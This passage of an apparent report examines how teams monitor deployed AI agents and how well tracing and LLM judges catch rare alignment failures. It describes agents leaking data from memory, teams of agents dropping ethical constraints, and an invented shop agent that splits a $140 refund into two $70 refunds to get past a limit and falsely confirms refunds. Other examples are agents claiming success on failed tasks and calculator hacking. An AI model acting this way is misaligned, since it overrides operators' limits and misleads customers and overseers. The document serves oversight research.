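3. repeated each request without the memory;
4. counted a violation only if it occurred with the memory, did not occur without it, and contained material traceable to the memory.

They then repeated this with increasingly long memories. In simulated medical and university offices, the violation rate reached roughly 30% to 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for a design that favoured recent entries. A typical danger is that an assistant answering one diabetic patient retrieves another's records and includes details from them in the reply. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office would have the problem.

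Their second test is closer to an alignment failure. They gave agents on two platforms 20 routine developer tasks that could expose passwords, and varied only the amount of unrelated material in memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposures became more common as memory grew. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other. The agents exposed passwords less often on the same tasks when they had less in memory, so lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. With only 20 tasks, the difference between the platforms is about four tasks.

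Long sessions can have a similar effect within a single task. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* that agents may break a safety rule set many turns earlier, even when nobody is trying to trick them. They measured a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5. Memory could also pass a bad goal from one session to the next. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, but they used prompts to make the first agent misaligned.

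A longer history can make a model safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open-weight models harmful requests after between zero and 20 ordinary tasks. All seven became safer after ordinary tasks, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, which improved the most, behaved safely 5.7% of the time when the harmful request came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after 20. The study concerns misuse, but it suggests that a lab that always opens with the harmful request may be testing some models when they are least safe.

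### Teams of agents

Some applications divide the work among several copies of a model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consultancy projects based on real US enforcement cases. One of these was to raise a regional bank's profits, based on a case in which a lender had used discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were software projects: a news recommender that could get more views by promoting misinformation, and a hospital system that could save money by missing cases of sepsis.

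Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than the same model working alone. On the consultancy projects, the ethics gap was 2.9 points on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.3 points after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

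The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical constraints that nobody wrote into a task tended to disappear, as the answer options did in map-reduce. When building the news recommender, single agents usually added hard-coded safeguards against misinformation, but teams almost never did. Second, agents that noticed a problem failed to stop it. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored emails from these agents and then dropped the agents from the mailing list. Software reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work, unlike the bank's reviewer, which could see the full rules and block an action.

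These tasks deliberately put profit and ethics in conflict, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to ordinary work. The researchers also found no consistent gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, but this is weak evidence that those models don't have one, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models will solve the problem. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents under attack, found that scaffold choice affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Shen, Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. There, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation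 than its predecessor, both alone and in a team, but working in a team worsened its recommendations by as much as before.

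## What do application teams measure and record?

Each application team runs its own scaffold every day and usually keeps some record of what happens. These records can reveal alignment failures only if they contain evidence of those failures and somebody looks for it.

### The routine

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents sets out a testing routine. At the shoe shop, it would look roughly like this:

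1. The team collects 20 to 50 test cases, mostly from its support queue and bug reports. Each case describes a situation, such as a customer who wants to return boots after 40 days, and defines success clearly enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict.
2. The team writes graders, each of which scores one aspect of a run. A grader can be a program that checks the order database, an LLM judge or a person.
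3. Before each change to the instructions, the tools or the model, the team runs an offline evaluation. The agent attempts every case several times, and the team compares the scores with those of the current version.
4. After release, the shop's software stores traces of live conversations.
5. In online evaluation, graders score a sample of those traces. They have less to go on than offline, because nobody has written down the right outcome for a live conversation.
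6. Staff read some traces by hand and follow up complaints.
7. When they find a failure, they turn it into a new test case.

Repeated attempts matter because the same agent can pass a case once and fail it the next time. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³).

The graders can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, partly because of grading errors such as marking 96.12 wrong when the expected answer was 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed these errors and used a less restrictive scaffold. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that the instructions for some of its own tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions therefore did worse than models that ignored them.

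Offline evaluation, like the labs' tests, mostly catches failures that someone has already seen or imagined. An unexpected failure is more likely to turn up in live traces, if someone reads them or writes a grader broad enough to flag it.

### How common is each practice?

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports figures from a public survey that 1,340 people answered in late 2025. LangChain sells LangSmith, a tool for tracing and evaluating agents, so its respondents probably use such tools more than most teams do.

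| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some monitoring of agents' runs | 89% | 94% |
| Traces of individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | not given |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Monitoring is much more common than evaluation. Even among respondents with agents in production, 94% monitor their agents but only 44.8% score live traffic, so at least 49% monitor without scoring. In a newer survey of enterprises, covered by Machine Learning Times, only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, and 17% had no dedicated evaluation tool.

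Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in pilot or full use, and interviewed 20 teams. Their main figures come from smaller groups:

- They report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. This comes from 31 respondents who could choose several methods, so it shows how many used human checks, and not how many relied on them most. LLM judges came second at 52%.
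- They report that 75% of teams forgo formal benchmarks. These are 15 of the 20 teams interviewed, which use A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead.
- They report that 68% of agents stop for a person within ten steps, based on 60 respondents. The data are from 2025, and agents may run for longer now.

In some of these systems, the agent proposes an action and an expert approves it. Some teams also have an LLM judge rate its confidence in each answer. They send the low-confidence answers to experts, along with a random sample of the rest, which can reveal failures that the judge doesn't recognise. About half the deployed agents serve the company's own employees, who are often well placed to notice a mistake, unlike the shoe shop's customers, who don't know the shop's rules.

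Many teams work less formally. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* and found practices ranging from "vibe checks", or informal impressions of the output, to systematic evaluation. They cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, in which teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

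Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and the doubts that expert testers had about the sycophantic GPT-4o support this view. But a team with only an impression has no failure rate to report to a lab. Some of the teams interviewed collected data but could not act on it, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model had caused a failure.

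The most recent figures suggest that products often fail after passing their tests. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of 140 self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. Of those whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or other AI feature pass internal tests and then fail a customer within the past year. The figure doesn't separate alignment failures from other faults, and a company that releases many features is more likely to have had at least one fail this way.

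### One refund, entry by entry

In an invented example, a customer returns a pair of $140 boots 12 days after delivery and asks where the refund is. The shop's instructions require the agent to pass refunds above $100 to a human, and the refund tool rejects any single refund above that amount. The agent requests $140, receives an error and then issues two refunds of $70.

What the shop can learn about this run depends on its tracing software. *Agent System Operations* (2026) compares tools that mostly collect metrics, logs and traces, and that add functions such as evaluation and experiment tracking. One of them, the open-source Langfuse, supports OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

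OpenTelemetry divides a trace into spans, each recording one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Its conventions for AI are still in development. The table applies two of them to the boots refund. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent as a whole.

| Operation | Default record | Extra record if the team opts in |
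|---|---|---|
| Agent starts | Agent's name and version, conversation number | The shop's standing instructions |
| Model call 1 | Model requested, exact version that replied, tokens used | The customer's question; a request to look up the order |
| Order lookup | Tool's name | Order number; boots, $140, delivered 12 days ago, return received |
| Model call 2 | Same fields as call 1 | A request to refund $140 |
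| Refund tool | Tool's name, type of error | $140; amount above limit |
| Model call 3 | Same fields as call 1 | A request to refund $70 |
| Refund tool | Tool's name | $70; success |
| Model call 4 | Same fields as call 1 | A request to refund another $70 |
| Refund tool | Tool's name | $70; success |
| Model call 5 | Same fields as call 1 | A message that the $140 refund is complete |

With the default settings, the shop would know that the refund tool ran three times and returned one error. It wouldn't know the amounts or what the agent told the customer. A false refund confirmation would be hard to find, because the trace would contain neither a refund call nor the agent's message claiming one.

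This default makes sense because prompts and outputs take up a lot of space and often contain personal data. For live products where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. Other tracing setups record more. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a LangSmith trace that includes the user's question, the retrieved text and the model's messages.

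Even if the shop opts in to everything, it may not get the model's full reasoning, because some labs provide only a summary or none of it. For the boots refund, the reasoning might show whether the model connected the error with its instruction to involve a human or thought the error was a technical limit on a single payment. Some researchers reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess.

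Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that logging systems commonly record inputs and outputs, but less often record reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. Most of these systems were built for research, so commercial practice may differ. OpenTelemetry's fields for a tool call don't include whether the agent was allowed to make it. To work that out later, a team would need to have kept the instructions that applied at the time of the call.

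If several agents share the work, the shop also needs a record of what they told each other. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems capture these exchanges less consistently. *Agent System Operations* includes a sample log in which a planner agent divides a refund request into a policy check, a refund call and a verification. If the shop stored only the planner's trace, it might see that the policy check had passed but not which rules the policy agent had received. This gap would be serious because ethical constraints tended to disappear at this kind of handover in the agent teams that Shen, Zhu and colleagues tested.

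An agent's actions can also have effects that don't appear in its tool calls. The shop's agent can only look up orders and issue refunds, but a coding agent might run a script that deletes files or contacts a website, and the trace might show only that the script ran. AgentSight, a research system, records such effects by monitoring the operating system from outside the agent. These records are harder to match to the agent's steps, and few systems combine them with an ordinary trace.

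The largest gap may be the runs that nobody examines. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month, its agent splits a refund in one out of 200, and the team scores a random 1% of conversations. That sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no split refunds (0.995¹⁰⁰), and LLM judges can miss any it does contain. A simple search for conversations with two successful refunds would find all 50, along with some legitimate refunds for two items. The team can run this search even on the default record, but someone has to think of it first.

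### Did it work, and was it allowed?

The boots refund would probably pass many teams' tests. The task-success grader below adapts the refund example in Anthropic's guide, and the authority grader checks whether the agent stayed within its instructions.

| Grader | Check | Boots refund |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The shop's system lists the boots as refunded | Pass |
| Task success | Each completed refund is $100 or less | Pass |
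| Task success | The customer received a clear and polite confirmation | Pass |
| Authority | The return was within 30 days of delivery | Pass |
| Authority | Refunds for the order total $100 or less, unless a human approved more | Fail |
| Authority | After an error or refusal, the agent did not seek the same result by a forbidden route | Fail |
| Authority | The agent's message to the customer matches the tool results | Pass |

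A program can check dates and totals, but recognising a workaround usually takes an LLM judge or a person. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, similarly has its judge flag refunds and other irreversible actions if the agent left out a disclosure the policy requires, or if the customer gave no clear sign of wanting the action. It also instructs the judge not to invent disclosure requirements, which seems a sensible precaution against false alarms.

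If the agent had obeyed its instructions and passed the boots case to a human, the shop's system would have shown no refund and the run would have failed the task-success grader. A team can avoid this in offline tests by writing a case where the right outcome is a handover. But in live traffic nobody has set the right outcome in advance, so a team that counts completed refunds would score the obedient agent lower.

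In many *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tasks, an agent can fully reach its goal only by using something it must leave alone, such as an unapproved payment. The people who could approve it are away, so an agent that follows the rule has to stop slightly short of the goal and report. A team that graded these tasks only on completion would favour agents that break the rule.

Anthropic's guide advises that it's often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". This makes sense for testing ability, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. But limits on an agent's authority often restrict how it may do a task, not just what it produces. Teams do sometimes check whether an agent respects such limits. The guide's refund example includes an identity check, and Descript, which makes video-editing software, tests whether its agent avoids breaking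 things as well as whether it does what the user asked.

The evidence that most graders check task success is indirect, because none of these surveys counted graders by what they check. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance as their top priority in developing agents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. In the August 2026 survey that Plumb describes, only 11% of respondents expected safety and policy evaluation to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability.

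*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, suggests how much a task-success grader can miss. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of these (28%). In 164 of those 254 runs, the agent lacked a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 completed the most runs (81.6%), but broke a rule in 36% of them. Across all models, the share of completed runs with a broken rule rose from 11% in the easiest setting to 45% in the hardest, so a team that tests only simple cases could badly underestimate how often its agent breaks rules.

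*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate. Of 58 runs in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect task score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. Many of the violations were minor, though. Across all the Claude runs, 449 of 723 recorded violations were for writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but which didn't necessarily change the outcome. If the shoe shop's authority grader treated every rule alike, the team could easily overlook a split refund among hundreds of formatting violations.

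### Do companies already measure what matters?

Companies already evaluate their deployed products through usage data, A/B tests and operational metrics. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that this doesn't make separate tests of alignment unnecessary. They say that clicks, response times, customer retention and completed tasks show whether a product achieves the company's goals, but not whether users can check its answers or whether they bear too much of the work of correcting misunderstandings. They would prefer to standardise what practitioners already do.

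This reply is convincing for those metrics but less so for traces and policy checks, which some teams also use. It also focuses on the user's goals, but an alignment failure can go against the operator's intentions too. For example, a shop loses control over its spending when its agent evades a refund limit, so the shop has a commercial reason to write a grader that checks whether the agent stays within its authority.

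The shop has less reason to look for failures that save it money. When the agent falsely confirms a refund, the conversation may end quickly, the customer may rate the conversation highly, and the shop pays out less. These metrics all improve, at least until customers notice that the money hasn't arrived. A team that stores messages and tool calls could find the failure earlier by comparing them, but the team would see no reason to in its operational metrics.

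## How likely is an automated judge to catch a rare failure?

The shop's staff can't read 10,000 conversations a month, so the team has to leave most of the search for workarounds to an LLM judge. A well-built judge can catch most of the failures it looks for. But if a failure is rare, the judge may have to grade many thousands of replies before one turns up, and most of its flags will probably be false alarms.

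### Building a judge

Suppose the team wants to find split refunds and similar workarounds.

1. The team writes a yes-or-no criterion for one kind of failure: after an error or refusal, did the agent get the same result by a route that its instructions forbid? It adds borderline examples, such as two refunds for two pairs of shoes.
2. Two people label a set of traces independently and settle their disagreements. The set has to contain real failures, so a small random sample usually won't do.
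3. The team splits the labelled traces into two parts. It runs a first version of the judge on one part, reads every verdict that differs from the human label, and revises the prompt.
4. It freezes the prompt and the judge model, then runs the judge on the held-out part. A score on the first part would be too flattering, because the team wrote the prompt to fit those traces.
5. It calculates the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless traces it flags).

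*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell when two points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, using 164 pairs that people had labelled. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87%) and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94 (a false-positive rate of 3%).

Even a good judge is of little use if its scoring criteria don't cover the failure. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 simulated conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automated quality gate flagged none. Yet in a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes were about the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation,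 and in 113 of those 114 conversations it deducted the points under brand voice.

The scores had no effect anyway, because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent didn't respond or broke a hard-coded check. Zhang and colleagues didn't verify every note the judge wrote, and they had chosen scenarios that were hard for the gate. Even so, a team needs to measure the sensitivity of the whole process, up to the point where a person hears about the failure.

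The judge also needs the relevant part of the trace. One customer in the coffee study mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that reads only the final reply can't detect that the cart contains milk. For some failures, the judge also needs the model's reasoning. OpenAI's judges for misalignment read the full reasoning, which application teams often can't get. When Williams and colleagues withheld the reasoning in their test on public chats, the average error in their misalignment forecasts rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

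### Why agreement with humans is a poor measure

Teams often report a judge's rate of agreement with human labels. This is a poor measure for rare failures, because a judge that catches none of them can score higher than one that catches most. For example, OpenAI measured calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a judge that never flags anything would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 99.96% of replies. A judge that catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would agree on only 99.0%.

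The same problem affects agreement between people. Two annotators in the coffee study independently looked for defects in 80 conversations and agreed on 72 (90%), but in 64 of those, neither found a defect. Both flagged only eight of the 16 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa partly corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

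One annotator flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged nine, so they would have agreed on about 74% of conversations by chance. Kappa is therefore about (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.61, well below the raw agreement of 90%. Kappa still doesn't measure how many failures a judge misses, so the team should report sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately.

In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had found a genuine defect that the other had missed. If a team relies on a single labeller, some of its judge's apparent false alarms may therefore be real failures.

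### Confident lies and other weaknesses

The shoe shop's false refund confirmation is particularly hard for a judge to catch, because the trace ends with the agent clearly stating that the refund went through. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs from a simulated customer-service benchmark and found that the agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs.

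Advani asked five judge models to tell these false claims from real successes and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen failure a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5, and no combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65. Giving the judge the full task specification didn't help.

Confident language seemed to lower the judges' suspicion ratings. They rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more suspicious than runs in which it falsely claimed success. The best score, 0.64, came from a prompt that left out the agent's closing message. All five judge models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

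A small classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, but it relied on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored about 0.67 to 0.70, depending on the type of classifier. A shop with the payment records should check those first, since they don't depend on how anyone words a message.

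Judges can also favour models like themselves. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether an answer contained commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but 97% of its verdicts there were correct, so it passed few failures of any kind. On the instruction-following benchmark, the effect was not statistically significant for most judges.

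Judges also favor models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four older families of open-weight models and found that judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Hiding the models' names does little to help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing the names reduced the bias, but only by about 8%. Pombal and colleagues found that a mixed panel of judges reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. For an application team, the safest choice is probably a judge from a different lab than the model under test, checked against human labels.

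Older research on judges focused on how an answer's position and length bias verdicts, and some of it is out of date. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, swapping the order of two answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), the swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. The newer judges penalize a padded answer even when it is the better one, whereas earlier judges rewarded padding.

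Padding answers or rewriting them in an emotional tone still lowered the accuracy of the 2026 judges from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some emotional rewrites changed the verdict of almost every judge, so adding more judges to a panel may not help in those cases. In all these tests, judges chose between two answers. A judge that grades a single trace can't have a position bias, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't test whether length and tone would still affect its verdict.

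### A judge that has to find evidence

One way to make a judge less impressionable is to have it justify each action from the trace. ProvenanceGuard, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, does this before an agent's tool call runs. It asks a language model up to three sets of questions and blocks the call at the first failure:

- Is the tool relevant to the step that the agent is trying to complete?
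- Does each value that should come from the context, such as an amount or a recipient, follow from the user's request or an earlier tool result?
- Does the context leave only one reasonable action? Here the model doesn't see the action that the agent has proposed, so it can't simply rationalise it.

The researchers compared this with a direct prompt that defined misalignment and asked for a verdict. They averaged the results over 11 judge models and two benchmarks.

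| Measure | Direct prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs flagged, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs flagged, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The first two rows, labeled "error rate" in the paper, count only missed failures. They are 100% minus the sensitivity, which rose from 55.7% to 97.9% on the first benchmark and from 67.6% to 81.3% on the second. The last row isn't quite a false-positive rate, because a run can succeed even when the agent guessed what an unclear request meant.

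The very large gain came on test cases chosen mostly because the user's request was incomplete, which the third question checks for. On WorkBench, which has a broader mix of errors, the benefit depended on the judge model. GPT-5 missed more misaligned runs with ProvenanceGuard (7.4%) than with the direct prompt (2.3%). The paper's definition of misalignment also includes many mistakes that would count as inability in this report. So the results are good evidence that structure helps a judge, but not that ProvenanceGuard would find 98% of the alignment failures in a shop's traffic.

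These results are even weaker evidence about false alarms on live traffic. In the Agent-SafetyBench set, 148 of 182 runs were misaligned, so at ProvenanceGuard's average rates, a flag would be correct about 97% of the time. If only one run in 1,000 were misaligned, a flag would be correct about 0.7% of the time at the same rates. The set's 34 aligned runs are also too few to measure a low false-positive rate. A judge that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of about 8%.

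### How many replies until one failure turns up

If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that a random sample of n replies contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of replies, a sample needs about 3/p replies to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies in real use, so a sample would need about 8,500 replies. At the rate OpenAI had forecast, 1.7 per 100,000, it would need about 176,000.

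These figures assume that the judge catches every failure. If its sensitivity is s, the team should replace p with p × s. At 80% sensitivity, the figures rise to about 10,600 and 220,000.

Many teams grade only a sample of their traffic. At the higher rate of calculator hacking, an application that produces 100,000 replies a month would produce about 35 cases. If the team grades a random 1% of those replies, the chance that the sample of 1,000 includes at least one case is about 30%, and the chance that the judge flags one is about 25%.

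The formula also assumes that the team picks replies at random. If every failure happened on Tuesday, when the payment system returned an unusual error, a team that graded only Monday's replies would miss them all, however many replies it graded.

### How many of the flags are real

To find a failure, someone must also recognise it among the false alarms. If 100,000 replies contain 35.2 real failures, a judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag about 28 failures and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless replies. Its precision, the share of flags that are real, would be 28 / 1,028, or just under 3%.

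The table shows how much this depends on the false-positive rate, again for 100,000 replies and 80% sensitivity.

| False-positive rate | False flags | Precision at 35.2 failures per 100,000 | Precision at 1.7 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 74% | 12% |

Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% would add only seven true flags at the higher rate. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 900 false flags, which would save 75 hours if a person needs five minutes to check each one. Teams looking for rare failures should put most of their effort into reducing false alarms, even if that means missing a few more cases.

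A false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower seems achievable for a narrow criterion. OpenAI's judge for calculator hacking flagged about 1.7 in every 100,000 replies in the simulation of GPT-5.4. Even if every flag was wrong, its false-positive rate there was only about 0.002%. Any team can use the same reasoning. If a judge flags 0.05% of live traffic, its false-positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.05%. To establish a rate below 0.1% by hand-labelling instead, the team would need about 3,000 harmless traces with no false flags.

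However, a low flag rate gives no information about sensitivity. The coffee brand's gate, for example, flagged nothing. Checking sensitivity by reading unflagged replies would also be slow. In the example above, the judge misses seven failures among roughly 99,000 unflagged replies, so a reviewer reading at random would find about one failure per 14,000 replies.

### Looking where the failures are

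Rare failures are often concentrated in one kind of task. For example, a model needs a browser tool to do calculator hacking. The shoe shop's agent doesn't have one, so it would never do it, but an assistant that constantly looks up figures might do it often.

Suppose all 35.2 failures per 100,000 replies occur in one kind of task that accounts for 1% of traffic. The failure rate within that task is then 3.5%, and a sample of 84 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If the team grades 1,000 replies from that task, the judge with the 1% false-positive rate flags about 28 failures and 10 harmless replies. The same judge's precision rises from under 3% to about 74% because failures make up a larger share of the replies it grades.

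A team can search for such tasks with an ordinary program. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that searches agents' traces for a behaviour a developer specifies in plain language. They considered it too expensive to have a model read all 252,557 sessions, so a program first looks for signs such as tool errors, certain arguments or a suspicious order of events, and a cheap model then reads only the candidates. With the same budget for model calls, this found more confirmed cases than having the model read sessions directly. Two human annotators both confirmed the behaviour in 84% of a sample of the results.

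The shop could use this method for split refunds by selecting conversations in which a refund error is followed by a successful refund. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for behaviours that leave such signs. The filter also misses some failures, in addition to those the judge misses.

If the team also wants to estimate a rate, it needs to account for how it chose the traces, because a rate of 3.5% among refund errors isn't the rate for the whole shop. Williams and colleagues suggest that labs do something similar by oversampling conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then weighting the results to correct for this.

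### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

A lab that receives a report will want to know how common the failure is. The share of replies that a judge flags is a poor answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from a 1978 article on medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version for failure rates:

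estimated failure rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

Here r is the share of replies flagged, f is the false-positive rate and s is the sensitivity. For GPT-5.4 judging paired review points, s is 87% and f is 3.2%. If it flagged 5% of a large set, the corrected estimate would be about 2%. If it flagged only 2%, the estimate would be −1.4%, which is impossible.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and f as well as in r. In its formulas, a positive verdict means "correct", so a team using them to count failures has to swap sensitivity and specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate). With the correction, the labelled set can contain a much larger share of failures than live traffic does. But the judge's error rates have to be the same in both, and staged failures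 may be easier to spot than real ones.

The correction is useful when failures are fairly common. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with error rates of 30% and 10% passes 30% of replies, and about 200 labelled examples narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points. That may be precise enough to compare two versions of a product.

The correction soon becomes useless for rare failures. The judge described earlier has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. If the team estimates that false-positive rate from 1,000 labelled harmless replies, the uncertainty in that estimate alone makes the corrected failure rate uncertain by about 780 per 100,000 in either direction, when the true rate is 35 per 100,000. The team would need to label nearly half a million harmless replies to distinguish that rate from zero.

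The correction also fails if the judge is hardly better than chance. As s approaches f, the denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. The correction fails completely if the judge flags nothing, because r is then zero and the formula can't give a positive answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that their gate's failure rate of 0% therefore puts no upper limit on the true rate, unless people also read some of the conversations.

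For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check every flag and divide the number of confirmed cases by the judge's sensitivity. If reviewers confirm 28 cases in 100,000 replies and the sensitivity is 80%, the estimate is 35 per 100,000. False alarms then take up reviewers' time but no longer distort the estimate. The sensitivity is still uncertain, but this affects the estimate much less. If the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, its true sensitivity is probably between 58% and 92%, which puts the rate between about 30 and 48 per 100,000. That range does not account for chance variation in the 28 confirmed cases.

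### What teams of different sizes can see

The next table shows how many replies a team has to grade for a 95% chance of flagging at least one real failure, if the judge has 80% sensitivity and failures are spread evenly over the traffic.

| Failure | Rate | Replies to grade | False flags at 1% | False flags at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming work not done, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT | 1 in 390 | 1,400 | 14 | 1 |
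| Calculator hacking, as measured | 1 in 2,800 | 10,600 | 106 | 11 |
| Calculator hacking, as forecast | 1 in 59,000 | 220,000 | 2,200 | 220 |
| A very rare failure | 1 in 10 million | 37 million | 370,000 | 37,000 |

An offline test set is too small to reliably include any of these failures. A set of 50 cases, the upper end of the range Anthropic suggests starting with, has about a 12% chance of including the most common failure in the table, unless someone wrote a case to provoke it.

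If a conversation has five replies on average, a small product with 1,000 conversations a month produces 5,000 replies. If its team grades them all, it can expect to catch a one-in-390 failure within nine days and a one-in-2,800 failure in about two months. The shoe shop, with 50,000 replies a month, would need about a week to catch the one-in-2,800 failure and more than four months to catch a one-in-59,000 failure, by which time the shop may have switched to another model. A product with a million conversations a month could collect enough replies to catch the one-in-59,000 failure in under two days. It would need more than seven months to catch the one-in-10-million failure, and its team would have to check tens of thousands of false flags.

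Grading only 1% of traffic makes each of these periods 100 times as long. The shop would then need 21 months to catch a one-in-2,800 failure.

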